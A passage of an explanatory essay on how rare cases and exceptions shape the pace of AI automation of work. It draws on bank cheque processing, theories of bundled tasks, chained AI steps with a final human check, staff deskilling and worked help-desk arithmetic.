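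A restriction also doesn't remove the work, because somebody still has to serve the customers the system turns away. The software that looks for eye damage from diabetes accepts only sharp photographs, so people with blurred ones still need a specialist. In the office example, suppose a rule sends 200 cases a day to people to catch the 100 real exceptions. That leaves 35 hours of human work, the same as for a system that raises 100 false alarms. A company that refused those 200 cases would report a fully automated service, but its competitors or customers would have to handle them.

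### Rebuilding the workplace

Banks had changed the cheque itself decades before Cabot Bank bought its cameras. In the early 1950s Bank of America introduced magnetic ink, which let banks print the account number along the bottom of each cheque in machine-readable characters. Machines could then sort cheques by bank and account without reading handwriting.

The amount on the same cheque was often still handwritten, and banks relied on people to type it in for another forty years. Both numbers are a few digits long, and any clerk can read either. Banks automated cheque sorting early because they had made the account numbers uniform, while the handwritten amounts still varied in form. This is some of the clearest evidence that variety delays automation, since the skill, the industry and the piece of paper were the same. The comparison isn't perfect, because a mistake in reading an amount may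 cost more than a mistake in sorting.

Redesign creates a few exceptions of its own, but with cheques it replaced many kinds of exception with one. When the machine could not read the magnetic line on a damaged cheque, an operator typed the information on a strip of paper and attached it to the bottom.

Designing out rare cases depends on who controls the inputs. A bank can print the account number on a cheque in advance, but not the amount, which only the customer knows. A warehouse owner can choose its containers, and Amazon's Sparrow arm was in regular use before Vulcan, which has to reach into crowded shelves fitted with elastic bands. A taxi company cannot redesign a city's streets or tell pedestrians how to behave. On this reasoning, tasks inside a single company's buildings should lose their rare cases sooner than tasks in public places, however many rare cases each had to begin with.

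Sometimes a rule prevents automation. When Autor and colleagues were writing, American bank customers could demand their cancelled paper cheques back each month, and two-thirds of Cabot's customers did. Federal rules also required the bank to return paper cheques to the banks that had issued them. Many low-paid workers packed cheques for posting. Changing the law to accept images would have ended that work without any advance in technology.

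### Exceptions that cannot be split off

Sending exceptions to people works only if someone can pick up a case in the middle. At 100 exceptions a day, the office in the example breaks even when each takes 60 minutes, ten times as long as an ordinary case. If people also check every case, it breaks even at 40 minutes. Someone new to a case could easily spend that long reading two years of correspondence to understand why a customer is angry, which an employee who had dealt with the customer all along would already know.

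In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano calls jobs like this messy and gives the example of a general contractor on a building site. The timber arrives late, the ground is too muddy for concrete and the electrician is quarrelling with the plumber. AI can draw the plans and calculate the loads. But the late timber affects the concrete, and the concrete affects the quarrel, so a company can't send one of these problems to a specialist and leave the others to a machine.

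Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu have turned this into a theory of weak and strong bundles, summarised in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*. In a weak bundle, different people could do the parts of a job, so AI can take over some of those parts. In a strong bundle, one person has to do them all, and the theory predicts that such jobs will be hard to automate until AI is extremely good. A job made up of rare cases could be either. The exceptions upstairs at Cabot Bank were a weak bundle when clerks specialised by type of exception, but the clerks did better when one person dealt with everything in an account.

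In this theory, variety alone does little to protect a job. Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano thinks kiosks may replace shop greeters and receptionists because the thinking involved is easy, even though every visitor wants something different. This contradicts the claim that rare cases delay automation however little skill a task needs. But it is a prediction, and a kiosk may succeed mainly because visitors with unusual requests give up or find another employee.

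### One check at the end of a chain

A rare case can also matter less than its position in a sequence of work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. When AI does several steps in a row, they form a chain, and a person checks only the last result.

Suppose an analyst's work consists of fetching data, analysing it and drafting a report. A check takes 10 minutes, and the AI starts again whenever the result fails the check. It gets the fetching and drafting right 90% of the time, but the analysis only 45%.

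- If the AI did only the analysis, it would need 2.2 attempts on average, which means 22 minutes of checking. The analyst could do the step by hand in 20.
- If the AI does all three steps, the whole chain is right 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9). That takes 2.7 attempts, or about 27 minutes of checking.
- If the analyst does the middle step by hand, the other two each need their own check. The total is about 42 minutes.

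A firm may have good reason to give AI a step that a person does better, even one full of awkward cases, if the steps on either side are easy for AI. Such a step may therefore pass to AI early. People may also keep steps that suit AI if those steps are scattered among others that don't. Demirer and colleagues compare preparing a lecture, where the research, slides and examples follow one another, with tutoring, where a teacher switches constantly between explaining and finding out what the student has misunderstood.

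One test combined ratings of O*NET tasks with data on how people use Claude. The steps that people gave to AI tended to be next to one another. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did less where those steps were more scattered. The same kind of step was also more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it did. The evidence is indirect, because an AI model worked out the order of the steps in each occupation.

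The arithmetic holds only if the final check finds mistakes from earlier steps. A report can read well even when the data for one region is missing, and a mistake caused by an unusual case early in a chain is the kind that someone who checks only the final result will not notice. Long chains are therefore likely to suit work whose errors show up in the result, such as a program that fails its tests.

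### The last ten per cent

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans discusses the remark in a guest post for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he argues that the outcome depends on what the remaining work is like. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning about expertise, if software did accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping and left them the exceptions, there could be fewer clerks on higher pay.

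Gans also expects people to do the remaining work better, because they can give it their full attention. This would make it more valuable to handle exceptions well, so the 15 minutes in the office example might be well spent.

Whether everyone keeps a job depends on demand. In the example, the same cases take 25 hours of people's work instead of 100, so the office needs all its staff only if the number of cases quadruples. Downstairs at Cabot Bank, the staff grew from 67 to 148 even though each cheque took less labour, because the number of cheques nearly tripled. Most of the extra cheques came from buying other banks, so the growth doesn't show that cheaper processing created demand.

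Office workers today seem to be changing tasks more than losing work. Noahpinion quotes a 2026 study of Danish workplaces by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found new tasks such as overseeing AI but no effect larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT. In software, many engineers now spend much of their time checking code that AI wrote. This is closer to the 58-hour arrangement than to the 25-hour one, because the engineers can't rely on the AI to point out which parts are wrong. If checking takes less work or the AI gets better at flagging its likely errors, the same arrangement could need far fewer people, so the lack of large effects in those two years is weak evidence about the next few.

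### Losing practice

When only the exceptions go to people, the remaining staff get more practice with rare cases, as Garicano's hierarchy would predict, so they won't necessarily lose their skills. Before automation, about 12 people handled the office's 1,000 daily cases, and each saw 8 exceptions a day. Afterwards, about 3 people each see more than 30. If a type of case comes up once in 10,000, each employee used to see it about once in 125 working days and now sees it about once in 31.

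People who handle only the rare cases lose practice with ordinary ones. This matters if they have to take over when the system fails, and it may also make exceptions harder to recognise, since people judge what is odd by what they are used to. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who only monitor an automatic process lose the skills they need when they have to step in. The problem is likely to be worst for staff who are seldom needed, such as the backup driver of a car that almost never makes a mistake, and mildest for those on a busy exceptions desk.

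Training new staff is a bigger difficulty. According to Coy, Garicano notes that juniors have traditionally done dull work in return for training, and AI is very good at the dull work. The office could once start beginners on the easy 90% of cases, but now their first case is an exception. Cabot Bank retrained its existing clerks in 80 hours, but they already knew at least one kind of exception, and managers found it hard to teach the ability to see the whole picture. If firms stop training juniors, they could run short of people to handle exceptions some years later, which would increase the pressure to automate those cases.

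### Order, or the share left to people?

At both invented help desks, 5% of requests are edge cases. If people take 6 minutes over an ordinary request and 15 over an exception that the AI passes on, handling the exceptions takes 12.5% of their former hours at either desk. Both companies can therefore start on the same day and save the same amount at first. The long tail makes a difference later, if the system learns from the cases that people settle. After 10,000 requests, the password desk needs almost nobody, while people at the parcel desk still work 4.6% of their former hours.

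On these assumptions, the tail of rare cases predicts how many people stay and for how long, but not which jobs get AI first. Much depends on whether the system can recognise an exception, whether the case can wait for a person, and whether that person can take it over without redoing the work. An unusual parcel claim can wait until morning, but a truck at motorway speed can't. A trucking company therefore has to solve the rare cases before it can start a driverless service, so a long tail delays the launch as well as the replacement of the last workers.

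The original claim defines taking over as full automation, and by that standard AI takes over the parcel desk long after the password desk, as the claim predicts. But both desks lose seven-eighths of their labour on the first day. An economist trying to predict when most of the work will disappear would learn more from the share of exceptions, the minutes each one takes and whether the system can spot them than from the number of kinds of exception.
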